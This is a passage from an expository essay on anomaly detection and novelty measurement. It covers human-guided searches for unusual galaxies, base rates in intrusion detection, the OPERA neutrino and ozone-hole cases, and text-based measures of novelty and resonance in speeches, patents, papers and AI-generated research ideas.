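In a smaller test, Etsebeth and colleagues labelled all 5,087 images in a separate set, which contained 184 anomalies. The anomaly score's top 500 included 15 of them, fewer than the 18 or so expected from choosing 500 images at random. With 500 ratings, the number rose to 84. In the feature space, the artefacts formed a dense group far from everything else, and the interesting objects formed another group near the edge. The features therefore held enough information to separate the two groups, as they sometimes did in the benchmark experiments. The score measured only how isolated each object was, and the ratings provided the missing information about which group the astronomers wanted.

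Ratings also help with light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes. Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues (2019), in *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*, searched 1,999 records from a public supernova catalogue. Their program shows an expert the top candidate from an isolation forest. If the expert calls it ordinary, the program changes how much each part of the forest contributes to the score, then shows the next candidate. Each method picked 40 candidates. Random choice found two anomalies, the isolation forest alone found six, and the program with feedback found 11.

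The two longer lists shared only one object. With feedback, the search missed five of the six anomalies that the plain forest had found, including three exceptionally bright supernovae. Five of the 11 anomalies it did find belonged to a single rare subtype. Although the expert's feedback improved the search, another of the 11 looked odd because the catalogue contained wrong measurements, according to a note in Ishida and colleagues' table.

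### Odd galaxies in the middle of the crowd

Astronomaly's first step relies on the assumption that interesting objects lie far from ordinary ones. Lochner (2026) shows in *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* that this assumption can fail when a neural network supplies the features. She compares two maps of galaxies from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify images. One map uses measurements astronomers designed by hand, based on ellipses fitted to each galaxy's outline. The galaxies that volunteers had called odd are scattered on this map, but most lie toward the edge. The other map uses a neural network's features, and there the odd galaxies form much tighter groups deep inside the cloud of ordinary ones.

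The network had become better at grouping similar odd galaxies, but this made them harder to find with an anomaly score. A group surrounded by ordinary galaxies has close neighbours on every side, so an isolation forest needs many cuts to separate its members. Lochner and Rudnick (2024), in *Astronomaly Protege*, suggest that this may happen because the training objective doesn't reward separating different groups, so the network can place similar images together without leaving a gap around them. Astronomaly's ratings can't fully fix the problem because they can't raise a low anomaly score.

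Lochner's group therefore developed Protege, which leaves out the anomaly score and predicts a person's rating directly from the features. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. After each batch of ratings, Protege selects more objects whose predicted rating is high or uncertain. Lochner argues that it may be more natural to learn what the user finds interesting from the start, because "anomaly" is hard to define and a search needs a person's ratings anyway to remove uninteresting objects.

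Lochner and Rudnick tested this on 1,031 radio sources, of which Lochner had given 86 a high rating. A random sample of 100 would contain about eight of these. Ranking the sources by a simple measure of complexity put 20 of the highly rated sources in the top 100, the original Astronomaly put 32, and Protege, after training on 100 ratings, put 48.

In Etsebeth and colleagues' data, which also had features from a neural network, odd objects lay near the edge rather than in the middle, as they had in Galaxy Zoo. They think the difference arose because Galaxy Zoo's images had gone through stricter selection. In *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, Sreejith and Nichol (2026) found that the best way to use ratings also depends on the data. They compared Astronomaly and Protege with PineForest, which repeatedly replaces the parts of an isolation forest that do worst at separating rated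 anomalies from ordinary objects. The table shows how many of the first 100 objects a user saw were interesting.

| Method | Variable stars, from light curves | Merging or disturbed galaxies, from images |
|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |

### Does this only find what the rater likes?

A program that learns from one astronomer's ratings may reproduce that astronomer's taste. To see how much tastes differ, Lochner, who was fairly new to radio galaxies, and Rudnick, who had decades of experience, each rated the same 100 radio sources. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 and differed by more than one point for only 12 sources. However, the two had often discussed which sources were interesting, so strangers might agree less.

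They also checked the ranking against 23 sources that an earlier paper on the same survey had singled out. Nine were too large or too faint for Protege's images, but 13 of the other 14 were in the top 2% of its ranking. Lochner, who supplied the ratings, had no part in choosing the 23, though she and Rudnick were among that paper's many authors. The result shows that Protege learned judgments that a wider group of radio astronomers shares, but it doesn't show that Protege would find objects the whole group would overlook.

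Protege did correct some of the raters' oversights. It gave high scores to a few sources that Lochner and Rudnick had rated low. When they looked again, they agreed that three of the four they discuss deserved attention. One had a faint halo with a long filament. They had missed these details while looking through many images.

Agreement is weaker in other settings. Fink sorts alerts from a telescope that watches for changes in the sky. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) reports that Fink's experts have no agreed definition of an anomaly. But they all regarded eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that regularly block each other's light, as ordinary. After training on such feedback, the system moved most of these binaries out of its top candidates.

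A search guided by a narrow set of ratings can miss many good candidates. In *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery*, Grespan, Verma and colleagues (2026) used Protege to search about 3.7 million galaxies for gravitational lenses. One astronomer rated 3,000 of the galaxies and marked 766 as possible lenses, but three experts judged only 34 of these to be good candidates. The search also missed 83 of 107 good candidates that astronomers already knew.

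Grespan and colleagues measured where the missed lenses lay in feature space. Lenses the search had found were typically about 2.1 from their nearest found neighbour. The missed lenses were typically 3.2 from the found ones, not much closer than ordinary galaxies at 3.7. For the nine most distant missed lenses, the features mostly described the central galaxy and captured little of the bent light around it. A rater interested in a wider range of objects would also have had trouble finding them, because the features didn't place them near other lenses.

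Even without human ratings, an anomaly score favours some kinds of object over others. Lochner and Bassett point out that Astronomaly's hand-made features can't detect the small, unusually green galaxies known as green peas, because the features describe shape and ignore colour. Choosing those features meant deciding in advance that shape mattered. In Grespan and colleagues' tests, an isolation forest could do worse than a random ordering at finding lenses, probably because it favoured noise and artefacts. When an astronomer rates images, the preference is at least visible, and another astronomer can repeat the search with different ratings.

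But a high rating doesn't show that an object is what it appears to be. Grespan and colleagues also regraded 358 lens candidates from earlier searches and concluded that 45 were not lenses. One of Etsebeth and colleagues' eight candidates was already a confirmed lens. Confirming the others would take further analysis and a spectrum, which records an object's light at each wavelength and can show whether the supposed background galaxy is farther away.

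### Instructions in words, and the cost of rarity

A recent alternative replaces ratings with written instructions. In *Identifying Scientifically Interesting Galaxies with Vision-Language Models* (2026), Cheng, Koblischke and Bovy asked general-purpose AI models to score 20,000 Hubble Space Telescope images for scientific interest. The set included 167 anomalies from an earlier search, which O'Ryan and Gómez describe in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025).

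| Ranking method | Known anomalies in the top 300 | Known anomalies in about the top 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, asked for scientific interest | 49.7% | 98.2% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 18.0% | 85.0% |
| Isolation forest | 10.8% | 70.1% |

Gemini also avoided most artefacts. Cheng and colleagues inspected its top 200 images and found that artefacts dominated only four. The model had presumably learned from scientific text and pictures what astronomers tend to value, so nobody had to rate any galaxies for it. But the 167 known anomalies had come from an algorithm trained on human feedback and from experts' judgement. The test therefore measures Gemini's agreement with astronomers, and it can't show whether Gemini would recognize something they have never described.

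About one image in 120 in the test set was a known anomaly, but Cheng and colleagues estimate that one in 1,200 would be more realistic for a survey. To estimate results at that rate, they multiplied the number of ordinary images at each score by ten. Gemini's cutoff would still catch 98.2% of the anomalies, but it would select 19,474 images instead of 2,095, and the share that were known anomalies would fall from 7.8% to 0.84%. An astronomer would have to look at nearly ten times as many images to find the same number of anomalies, even though the model was no worse at recognizing them.

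### Unusual traffic and malicious traffic

Rarity is a still greater problem in computer security. Suppose an intrusion detector, which monitors a network for attacks, examines a million events, ten of which are attacks. With a power of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches nine attacks but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless events. An alert therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of being an attack.

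If $\pi$ is the share of events that are attacks, $\beta$ the power and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, the general formula is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Raising the power to 100% would add only one true alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one false alert per 111,000 harmless events. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument and concludes that false alarms limit an intrusion detector more than missed attacks do.

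Better statistics can reduce false alarms caused by chance, but many false alarms concern events that really are unusual, such as a company moving its nightly backup to the afternoon or an employee logging in from a hotel abroad. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, describe a "semantic gap" between an anomaly detector's report that traffic differs from the past and what a network operator needs to know, which is whether the traffic is an attack. The answer can depend on local rules. For example, a bank may forbid file-sharing software that is common at a university, though the traffic looks the same in both places.

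Sommer and Paxson also explain why machine learning had worked better in other fields. It is generally good at finding things similar to examples it has seen, but it has no examples of an unknown attack. Mistakes also matter more than in a shop's product recommendations, where a customer can easily ignore a bad suggestion. Sommer and Paxson advise developers to start with a particular kind of attack and work out why it should look different from ordinary traffic. In the terms of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this means specifying the alternative before choosing the test. Systems that look for signatures of known attacks are also built around a specified alternative, but they can miss an attack that matches no signature.

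Later evidence suggests that the gap remains. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed security analysts for *99% False Positives*. The participants attributed most false alarms to what the paper calls benign triggers, in which the detector correctly identified the behaviour it was designed to detect, but the behaviour was legitimate. Analysts recognized these cases using knowledge of the organization that was often missing from the network data.

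Published test results can hide the problem. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in every one. They also re-examined a well-known anomaly detector that uses a group of neural networks to reconstruct network traffic. On recordings of an attack by the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, a simple rule based on the number of packets did better. The rule worked because the attack flooded the network with traffic. It would miss a quieter attack and might flag a harmless surge in traffic from a popular video.

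A second check can help if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose an analyst runs the 10,009 alerts through another test that also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. About eight attacks and 100 false alarms would remain. But if the second test also measures how unusual the traffic is, it will tend to flag the same backups and hotel logins and so help much less.

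### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Physicists at the OPERA experiment faced the same difficulty with one surprising measurement. OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, from a beam produced 730 kilometres away at CERN, near Geneva. In September 2011, the collaboration reported that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would, on a journey that takes light about 2.4 milliseconds. If this was true, they were breaking a limit set by Einstein's theory of relativity.

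The estimated uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the result lay six standard deviations from what relativity predicts. If errors follow a bell curve, a departure that large has a probability of about one in 500 million, which made chance an implausible explanation. But the calculation covered only the errors that the team had identified and measured, so it could not distinguish new physics from a fault that nobody had listed.

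Some earlier evidence suggested an error in OPERA's measurement. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth only a few hours before its light, which takes longer to escape from the star. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. However, those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so a physicist could still suppose that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light.

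The collaboration repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses from CERN, in case it had misjudged when the neutrinos in a long pulse left. The 20 neutrinos recorded in this run were again about 62 nanoseconds early. The agreement ruled out that error, but both measurements relied on the same timing equipment at Gran Sasso.

The fault was in that equipment. An optical fibre carried the time from a satellite receiver to the detector's main clock, and its connector was not fully plugged in. This delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran behind and recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. A second fault, in an oscillator, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

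Inspecting the cable revealed a possible cause, and other detectors showed that it had affected the data. LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, had recorded some of the same cosmic-ray particles as OPERA over several years, and comparing the arrival times showed that OPERA's clock had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds during the period of the neutrino measurements. In March 2012, another Gran Sasso experiment, ICARUS, reported that seven neutrinos from the short-pulse run had arrived at the time expected for particles moving at the speed of light. In May, four experiments at the laboratory, including a corrected OPERA, timed a new set of pulses and found no sign that neutrinos travel faster than light.

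### Low ozone readings that were real

The Antarctic ozone hole was a real discovery that looked like a fault. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen. The October average dropped from about 300 Dobson units (the standard measure of the amount of ozone overhead) in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984.

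An American satellite, Nimbus 7, had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. According to a popular story, NASA's computers automatically threw away the low readings as errors, and the agency found the hole only when it rechecked its data after the British paper came out.

Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite's ozone measurements, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as probable errors, because nobody had reliably measured values that low, but it kept the readings. In 1984, while processing data from October 1983, the team noticed a sudden increase in flags over Antarctica. They concluded that the low values were real and submitted a summary for a conference in the summer of 1985, but the British paper came out first.

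The popular story is therefore right that the readings were flagged but wrong that they were deleted. This matters because flagged readings can still be checked. The flag also had a direction, because its designers treated unusually low ozone as a sign of a fault. That was reasonable given the earlier records, which came from before the hole had grown deep.

The team's first comparison made the satellite readings look less reliable. A ground instrument at the South Pole had recorded about 300 Dobson units when the satellite showed fewer than 180. The ground figures later turned out to be wrong because the instrument was faulty, so an independent check had contradicted a true result. OPERA's repeat measurement, by contrast, had agreed with a false result because it used the same clock as the original.

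The Halley Bay record confirmed that the loss was real. The British team measured ozone from the ground, using sunlight that passed down through the atmosphere, while the satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back into space. A fault in one instrument could not have produced the same decline in the other. *Nimbus 7 satellite measurements of the springtime Antarctic ozone decrease* (Stolarski and colleagues, 1986) showed that the loss extended over most of the continent. Finding the cause required other evidence. In 1987, researchers sent aircraft into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, a product of the reactions that destroy ozone, was high.

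## Studies of texts that compare an idea with its past and its future

Physicists could show that OPERA's result was wrong because other detectors could time the same neutrinos. An idea in a speech, an article or a patent often has no such independent check, but later writers may take it up or drop it. Several research groups have measured which happens by comparing each text with those before and after it.

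### Novelty, transience and resonance

The usual method describes each text as a mixture of topics. A program called a topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "bishop", "clergy" and "parish", and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. If $s^{(j)}_i$ is the share of topic $i$ in the $j$-th text, the KL divergence of that text from another text $k$ is

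$$\mathrm{KL}\big(s^{(j)} \,\Vert\, s^{(k)}\big) = \sum_i s^{(j)}_i \log_2 \frac{s^{(j)}_i}{s^{(k)}_i}.$$

The result is in bits because the logarithm has base 2, and it shows how much two texts differ but not which is better.

Barron, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Individuals, institutions, and innovation in the debates of the French Revolution*, averaged this divergence over the previous $w$ texts to get novelty, and over the next $w$ texts to get transience. Resonance is the difference between them:

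$$N_w(j) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{d=1}^{w} \mathrm{KL}\big(s^{(j)} \Vert s^{(j-d)}\big), \qquad T_w(j) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{d=1}^{w} \mathrm{KL}\big(s^{(j)} \Vert s^{(j+d)}\big), \qquad R_w(j) = N_w(j) - T_w(j).$$

Suppose a field has three topics, and every text so far has given them shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Three new documents appear, and the field then shifts to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Topic shares of the document | Novelty (bits) | Transience (bits) | Resonance (bits) |
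|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.10 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 1.32 | −1.32 |

The first two documents are equally novel, but only the first resembles what came later. If the field had moved to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 instead, their results would be swapped. Nobody could have calculated either document's resonance on the day it appeared.

Unlike the divergence, resonance can be positive or negative, depending on the order of the texts. Reversing the order swaps novelty and transience, so a resonance of 2.05 becomes −2.05.

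An analyst can see that the first two documents differ without waiting for later texts. The second topic contributes 2.4 bits to the first document's novelty, and the third topic contributes 2.4 bits to the second's. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026), which studies research on general relativity, uses separate contributions like these to find what makes an author's work differ most from the field. It also checks whether a feature runs through most of the author's publications or comes from a single long or unusual one.

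If no earlier text contained a topic, the topic's past share is zero and the divergence becomes infinite. Researchers avoid this by smoothing, which gives every topic at least a small share, but the measured novelty then depends on the share they choose. If a new topic makes up 80% of a document, lowering its assumed past share from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds 2.7 bits of novelty, more than the total for either novel document in the table. *Trajectories of Change* (2025) smooths with word frequencies from its entire collection, so a word that later became common can look less new than it was.

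### Lasting patterns in the French Revolution

Barron and colleagues applied their measures to 44,913 speeches given between July 1789 and September 1791 in the first parliament of the French Revolution. They described each speech with 100 topics and repeated the comparison for windows ranging from one speech to 5,000 speeches, which covers about three months of debate.

Most novel speeches were also transient, so new patterns usually disappeared quickly. But there were many exceptions, and speeches in the top quarter for novelty and the bottom quarter for transience were easy to find. On average, resonance also rose with novelty, which Barron and colleagues call an innovation bias. They found this bias for windows of up to about 1,000 speeches, and it faded in longer ones, so "lasting" in this study often means hours or days.

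Novelty and resonance are linked partly because resonance is calculated from novelty. If novelty and transience varied equally and had a correlation of 0.8, each extra bit of novelty would go with an average of 0.2 extra bits of resonance. Reversing the order of the speeches would give the same result.

Comparing speakers with what their novelty would predict is more informative. The table shows this comparison for windows of 36 speeches, or about half a day. The figures are in standard deviations from the average speech.

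| Speaker or role | Novelty | Resonance | Resonance above or below prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pétion (left) | 0.10 | 0.28 | +0.25 |
| Robespierre (left) | 0.11 | 0.18 | +0.14 |
| Cazalès (right) | −0.44 | 0.08 | +0.21 |
| Maury (right) | −0.46 | 0.07 | +0.20 |
| Vernier (finance specialist) | 0.55 | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| Committee members introducing new business | 1.31 | 0.12 | −0.27 |

The radicals Robespierre and Pétion introduced new patterns of speech that others continued. The conservatives Maury and Cazalès mostly kept to existing patterns, and later speakers did too. A speaker could therefore have high resonance either by changing the conversation or by keeping it the same.

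Low resonance is also ambiguous. From about the end of October 1790, the parliament increasingly accepted committee proposals with little discussion. The speeches introducing these proposals had high novelty but unusually low resonance because members agreed and turned to other business. Barron and colleagues think the same probably happened with specialists like Vernier, who may have settled questions so completely that nobody needed to discuss them further.

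High resonance doesn't imply agreement. If a speaker raises a new subject and everyone else attacks the speaker's position on it, the subject persists and the speech gets a high score. An event outside the chamber can also make the first person to mention it look influential, even if everyone would have talked about it anyway.

### The same measures in shared storytelling

In *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025) adapted these measures to stories that museum visitors wrote in turns with a language model. The visitors made 3,230 contributions to 27 stories. The researchers measured novelty by how poorly a separate model predicted a turn from the story so far, and transience by how poorly it predicted the following text from that turn.

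The visitors' turns were more novel than the language model's. Resonance rose with novelty, with a slope of 0.97 for visitors and 0.84 for the language model, and Fundal and colleagues conclude that surprising contributions tended to persist. However, with both quantities measured in bits, the slope would be 1 if a turn's novelty had no relation to how predictable the following text was. The visitors' turns also had higher average transience. The results show that people wrote less predictably, but are weak evidence that their surprising ideas lasted.

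A turn can also be hard to predict just because it contains rare names or unusual spelling. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) corrects for this by taking the turn's average surprisal given the story so far and subtracting its average surprisal without the story. If a turn averages 7 bits per word on its own and 5 after the story, its novelty is −2, because the story made it easier to predict.

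### Articles and novels ahead of their time

In *Locating the Leading Edge of Cultural Change*, Griebel, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested whether measures of this kind agree with other evidence of cultural change. They used 40,407 articles on literary studies, 43,081 on economics and 8,918 works of English-language fiction. They call novelty minus transience "precocity", because a text can resemble later ones without having influenced them.

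They calculated precocity in three ways. Two compared passages with texts from the 20 years before and the 20 years after, using either topics or vectors from a neural network. The third used perplexity, which is the exponential of a language model's average surprisal per word. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 60 equally likely words. Griebel and colleagues trained models on earlier and later periods and calculated

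$$\text{precocity} = 2\cdot\frac{P_{\text{past}} - P_{\text{future}}}{P_{\text{past}} + P_{\text{future}}},$$

where $P$ is the text's perplexity under each model. A text with a perplexity of 60 under the past model and 40 under the future one has a precocity of +0.4. Swapping the two gives −0.4.

They used authors' ages and prominence as outside evidence, measuring prominence by citations for articles and by mentions in literary journals for fiction. The table shows how much of the variance in age and in prominence the measures explained. The regressions also included novelty as a separate term and controlled for publication date.

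| Outside evidence | Topics | Neural network vectors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, literary studies | 8.2% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Citations, economics | 6.3% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| Mentions by critics, fiction | 7.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Author's age, literary studies | 3.3% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Author's age, fiction | 5.1% | 8.3% | 1.4% |

Griebel and colleagues summarize their best results as explaining 7% to 9% of the variance in prominence, although the economics figure is slightly higher. They point out that nobody knows how much an author's prominence depends on innovation, so a much higher figure might not be possible. The age results make the measure more convincing. Younger literary scholars tended to get fewer citations, so a measure that only picked out famous authors would not also have picked out young ones.

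These figures are based only on the quarter of each text's passages with the highest precocity. Averaging all the passages never gave a better result, so the most forward-looking part of a text may matter more than its general character.

Comparisons with earlier and later texts both contributed information. Difference from later texts was slightly stronger evidence of failure than difference from earlier texts was of success. With the perplexity method, comparisons with later texts alone explained less than half as much variance as comparisons with both.

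Some individual cases show how precocity differs from influence. The early twentieth-century critic Carl Dahlström wrote articles that anticipated later trends, but hardly anyone has cited them. The philosopher Jacques Derrida's articles in the literary journals were cited often but were not especially precocious. Griebel and colleagues suggest that literary scholars could admire a visiting philosopher's work without starting to write philosophy.

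### Prescience is not progress

Vicinanza, Goldberg and Srivastava (2022) introduced the future-only method in *A deep-learning model of prescient ideas*. They call a sentence prescient if it is hard to predict for a language model trained on text from the sentence's own period, but easier for one trained on text from a later period. Simmons (2024) reports in *To Discover Breakthrough Ideas, Look to the Outsiders* that they applied this method to 5 million speeches in the US Congress, 4.2 million court decisions and transcripts of 108,000 company earnings calls.

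Prescient ideas were more common at the edges of each field than at its centre. State appeals courts were 22 times as likely as the US Supreme Court to produce highly prescient decisions, and the smallest companies were eight times as likely as the largest to produce prescient ideas. *Who Sees the Future?* (Vicinanza, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2020), an earlier working paper on earnings calls, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in prescience was associated with a 4% increase in annual stock returns. Investors may therefore have a reason to care about prescience even if it is unrelated to whether an idea is true.

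Vicinanza told Simmons that anyone can be novel by talking gibberish, but gibberish is prescient only if other people start talking that way. He also warned against confusing prescience with progress. The method gave high scores to Newt Gingrich, whose extreme partisanship was unusual in the late 1980s and later became more common. It also picked out Senator John Stennis, who opposed every civil rights bill of the 1960s. Stennis argued that policy should not be based on race, which anticipated later campaigns against affirmative action. A high score means that other politicians came to speak in similar ways, and readers have to judge separately whether that was an improvement.

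### Patents that look like later patents

Citations also record influence, but they can be misleading for old inventions. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had only ten recorded citations by March 2018, and the first was made in 1956. A patent for a method of swinging on a swing, issued to a five-year-old in 2002, had 11 citations by June 2018, including some from patents on DNA-binding proteins.

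Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, give these examples and propose comparing the patents' texts instead. They collected more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010 and gave each pair a similarity $\rho$ between 0 and 1. A patent's importance is its total similarity to later patents divided by its total similarity to earlier ones:

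$$q_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{later}} \rho_{j,i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{earlier}} \rho_{j,i}}.$$

If a patent's similarities to earlier patents add up to 20 and its similarities to later ones add up to 60, its importance is 60/20, or 3. A patent in an established technology might have a total of 60 for each, giving it an importance of 1.

The similarity measure gives rare words more weight, but a word's rarity changes over time. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later appeared in tens of thousands of patents. If rarity were calculated from the whole collection, the phrase would get little weight, which would hide what was new about Tesla's patent. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculate rarity using only the patents that came before the earlier one in each pair.

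The text measure was tested on about 250 inventions from lists of historic patents. On average, these ranked at the 74th percentile by text and the 54th by citations. Most of that gap came from comparing patents across periods. After an adjustment for year of issue, the averages were the 78th percentile by text and the 75th by citations. The text measure also made serious mistakes, ranking pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

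A patent can score highly without having caused the change that followed. Kelly and colleagues note that it may instead be part of a shift that an earlier patent started. A related problem can arise when two inventors file on the same day, as Bell and Elisha Gray did for the telephone on February 14, 1876. If two such filings had identical texts, they would get the same score even if every later inventor had read only one of them.

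The way a researcher represents text can also change the result. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the average similarity between US patents issued in the same year, going back to 1836. Patents seemed to become more alike over time, by about 1.5 standard deviations, when represented by weighted word counts, but less alike by about the same amount when represented by vectors from a neural network. Ganguli and colleagues trust the neural network more because it was better at recognizing pairs of inventions that patent examiners had judged identical.

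They did not test Kelly and colleagues' ratio of later to earlier similarity. But Kelly and colleagues also use weighted word counts, so it would be worth checking whether their rankings stay the same when the texts are represented differently.

### Why novel papers can take years to succeed

A novel paper that eventually succeeds may look unsuccessful at first. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) count a paper as novel if its references combine journals that no earlier paper had combined, and they give more weight to more difficult combinations. They found that novel papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors (average citations per article) than expected.

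Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of becoming "big hits", the 1% most cited papers in their field and year, according to a Social Science Space post about the study. If 1% of comparable ordinary papers became big hits, about 1.4% of highly novel ones would, so novelty is a very poor way to pick out individual successes even though it raises the chance of great success.

According to a summary on VoxEU, novel papers were less likely to be highly cited when the researchers counted citations for under five years. They had a significantly higher chance of being big hits only after at least nine years. A funder could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether novelty is an advantage by looking at citations after three years or after ten.

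A language model can score a paper's novelty as soon as the paper appears, but the score does not show whether the paper departs from earlier work in a good direction or a bad one. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated the perplexity of more than two million abstracts, using models whose training had ended before the papers came out. With one of these models, ordinary research articles had an average perplexity of 9.15, while papers from three lists of breakthroughs and notable findings averaged 11.02, 12.19 and 12.25. Retracted research articles averaged 12.09, which is within the range of the three lists.

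Journal prestige showed the same pattern. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were more common in both the most and the least prestigious 5% of journals. In the arts and humanities, they were less common in the top 5% and more common in the bottom 5%. A reader would therefore need to know a paper's field before treating high perplexity as even a weak sign of prestige.

Zhang and Evans acknowledge that surprise alone can't predict success, but suggest that funders could use it to find risky ideas early. Most of the papers in their main analysis appeared after March 2023, so the study couldn't show which ones would still matter ten years later.

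### Influence and truth

Researchers can only score a text once enough later texts exist to compare it with. Griebel and colleagues needed 20 years of texts on each side, so they could only assess journal articles published up to 1996 or 1997. A shorter window lets researchers score texts sooner. *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (Borges and Cajueiro, 2023) used 12 months to study a fast-moving field, and Kelly and colleagues found that even the first year of later patents helped predict citations after that. But a short window can miss an idea that takes decades to win acceptance. Alfred Wegener correctly proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists did not accept this until the 1960s.

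Measuring resonance over a long window still doesn't show whether an idea is true. In the three-topic example, the first document has a resonance of 2.05 bits whether its main topic is a correct theory or a mistake that everyone adopts. For much of the twentieth century, doctors commonly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A text that helped to spread this view could have had high resonance for decades, though the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes many ulcers. Zhang and Evans mention that the discovery of the bacterium's role at first met with scepticism, so the better explanation could have looked less successful.

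Refuting an idea can even raise its score, because the refutations use the same words. OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos prompted many papers within months, some proposing explanations and others arguing that the result must be wrong. A topic model would detect the new subject in both kinds of paper.

Early attention can also make an idea last. Suppose two equally good ideas each start with one paper, and every new paper takes up one of them with a probability equal to its share of the papers so far. In the long run, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one idea will end up with more than three quarters of the papers. If one idea instead starts with two papers because its author is famous, it will finish ahead three times out of four. Its papers would then look more like the future of the field, even though neither idea was better.

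Sociologists call the tendency of prominent people to attract more attention the Matthew effect, and Griebel and colleagues give it as a reason not to rely on citations alone. Similarly, Goldberg told Simmons that a large company may have enough power "to shape the world to fit its ideas". Vicinanza and colleagues found more prescience in small companies, so this power can't fully explain their results. But none of these studies assigned early attention at random, which would be the most direct way to measure how much of an idea's later success it caused.

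## Novelty scores and correctness checks for AI-generated ideas

A language model can write thousands of research ideas in a day, but developers can't wait 20 years to see which ones anticipated where a field would go. They therefore score ideas immediately, often for novelty. For a few kinds of ideas, they can also check whether the idea is right.

### How an idea gets its novelty score

The cheapest method measures distance. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. If $e_g$ is the vector of a generated idea and $e_c$ the vector of an earlier text, the semantic distance between them is

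$$1 - \cos(e_g, e_c).$$

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes another method, in which a program retrieves the papers most closely related to an idea and gives them to a language model along with the idea. The model outputs "novel" or "not novel" with an explanation. This can detect an old idea restated in new words, but only if the search finds the right paper.

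A developer can also ask a model to rate an idea's novelty directly, or combine several methods. *LigBench* (2026) gives a weight of 0.7 to a score based on similarity to retrieved papers and 0.3 to a model's rating. If the similarity-based score is 8 out of 10 and the model's rating is 6, the final score is 7.4.

### A true idea and a false one with the same score

Suppose researchers have studied a certain drug only as a treatment for high blood pressure. A model generates two new ideas, that the drug also slows hearing loss and that it also slows hair loss. In a simplified three-dimensional space, the earlier papers lie at (1, 0, 0), the hearing idea at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the hair idea at (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both ideas have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the earlier papers, and therefore a semantic distance of 0.4. A literature search finds nothing on either idea, so both count as novel.

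If the drug protects hearing but does nothing for hair, the idea about hearing is a discovery and the idea about hair is a mistake. Their vectors reflect the difference in topic but not which idea is correct. None of the scores would change if the drug worked on hair instead, because they depend only on texts written before anyone ran a trial.

Opposite claims can be even harder to tell apart. "The drug slows hearing loss" and "the drug speeds up hearing loss" share most of their words, so an embedding model may place them close together. Bao, Wu and colleagues note in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) that embedding similarity does not separate the objects, relations and mechanisms in a hypothesis.

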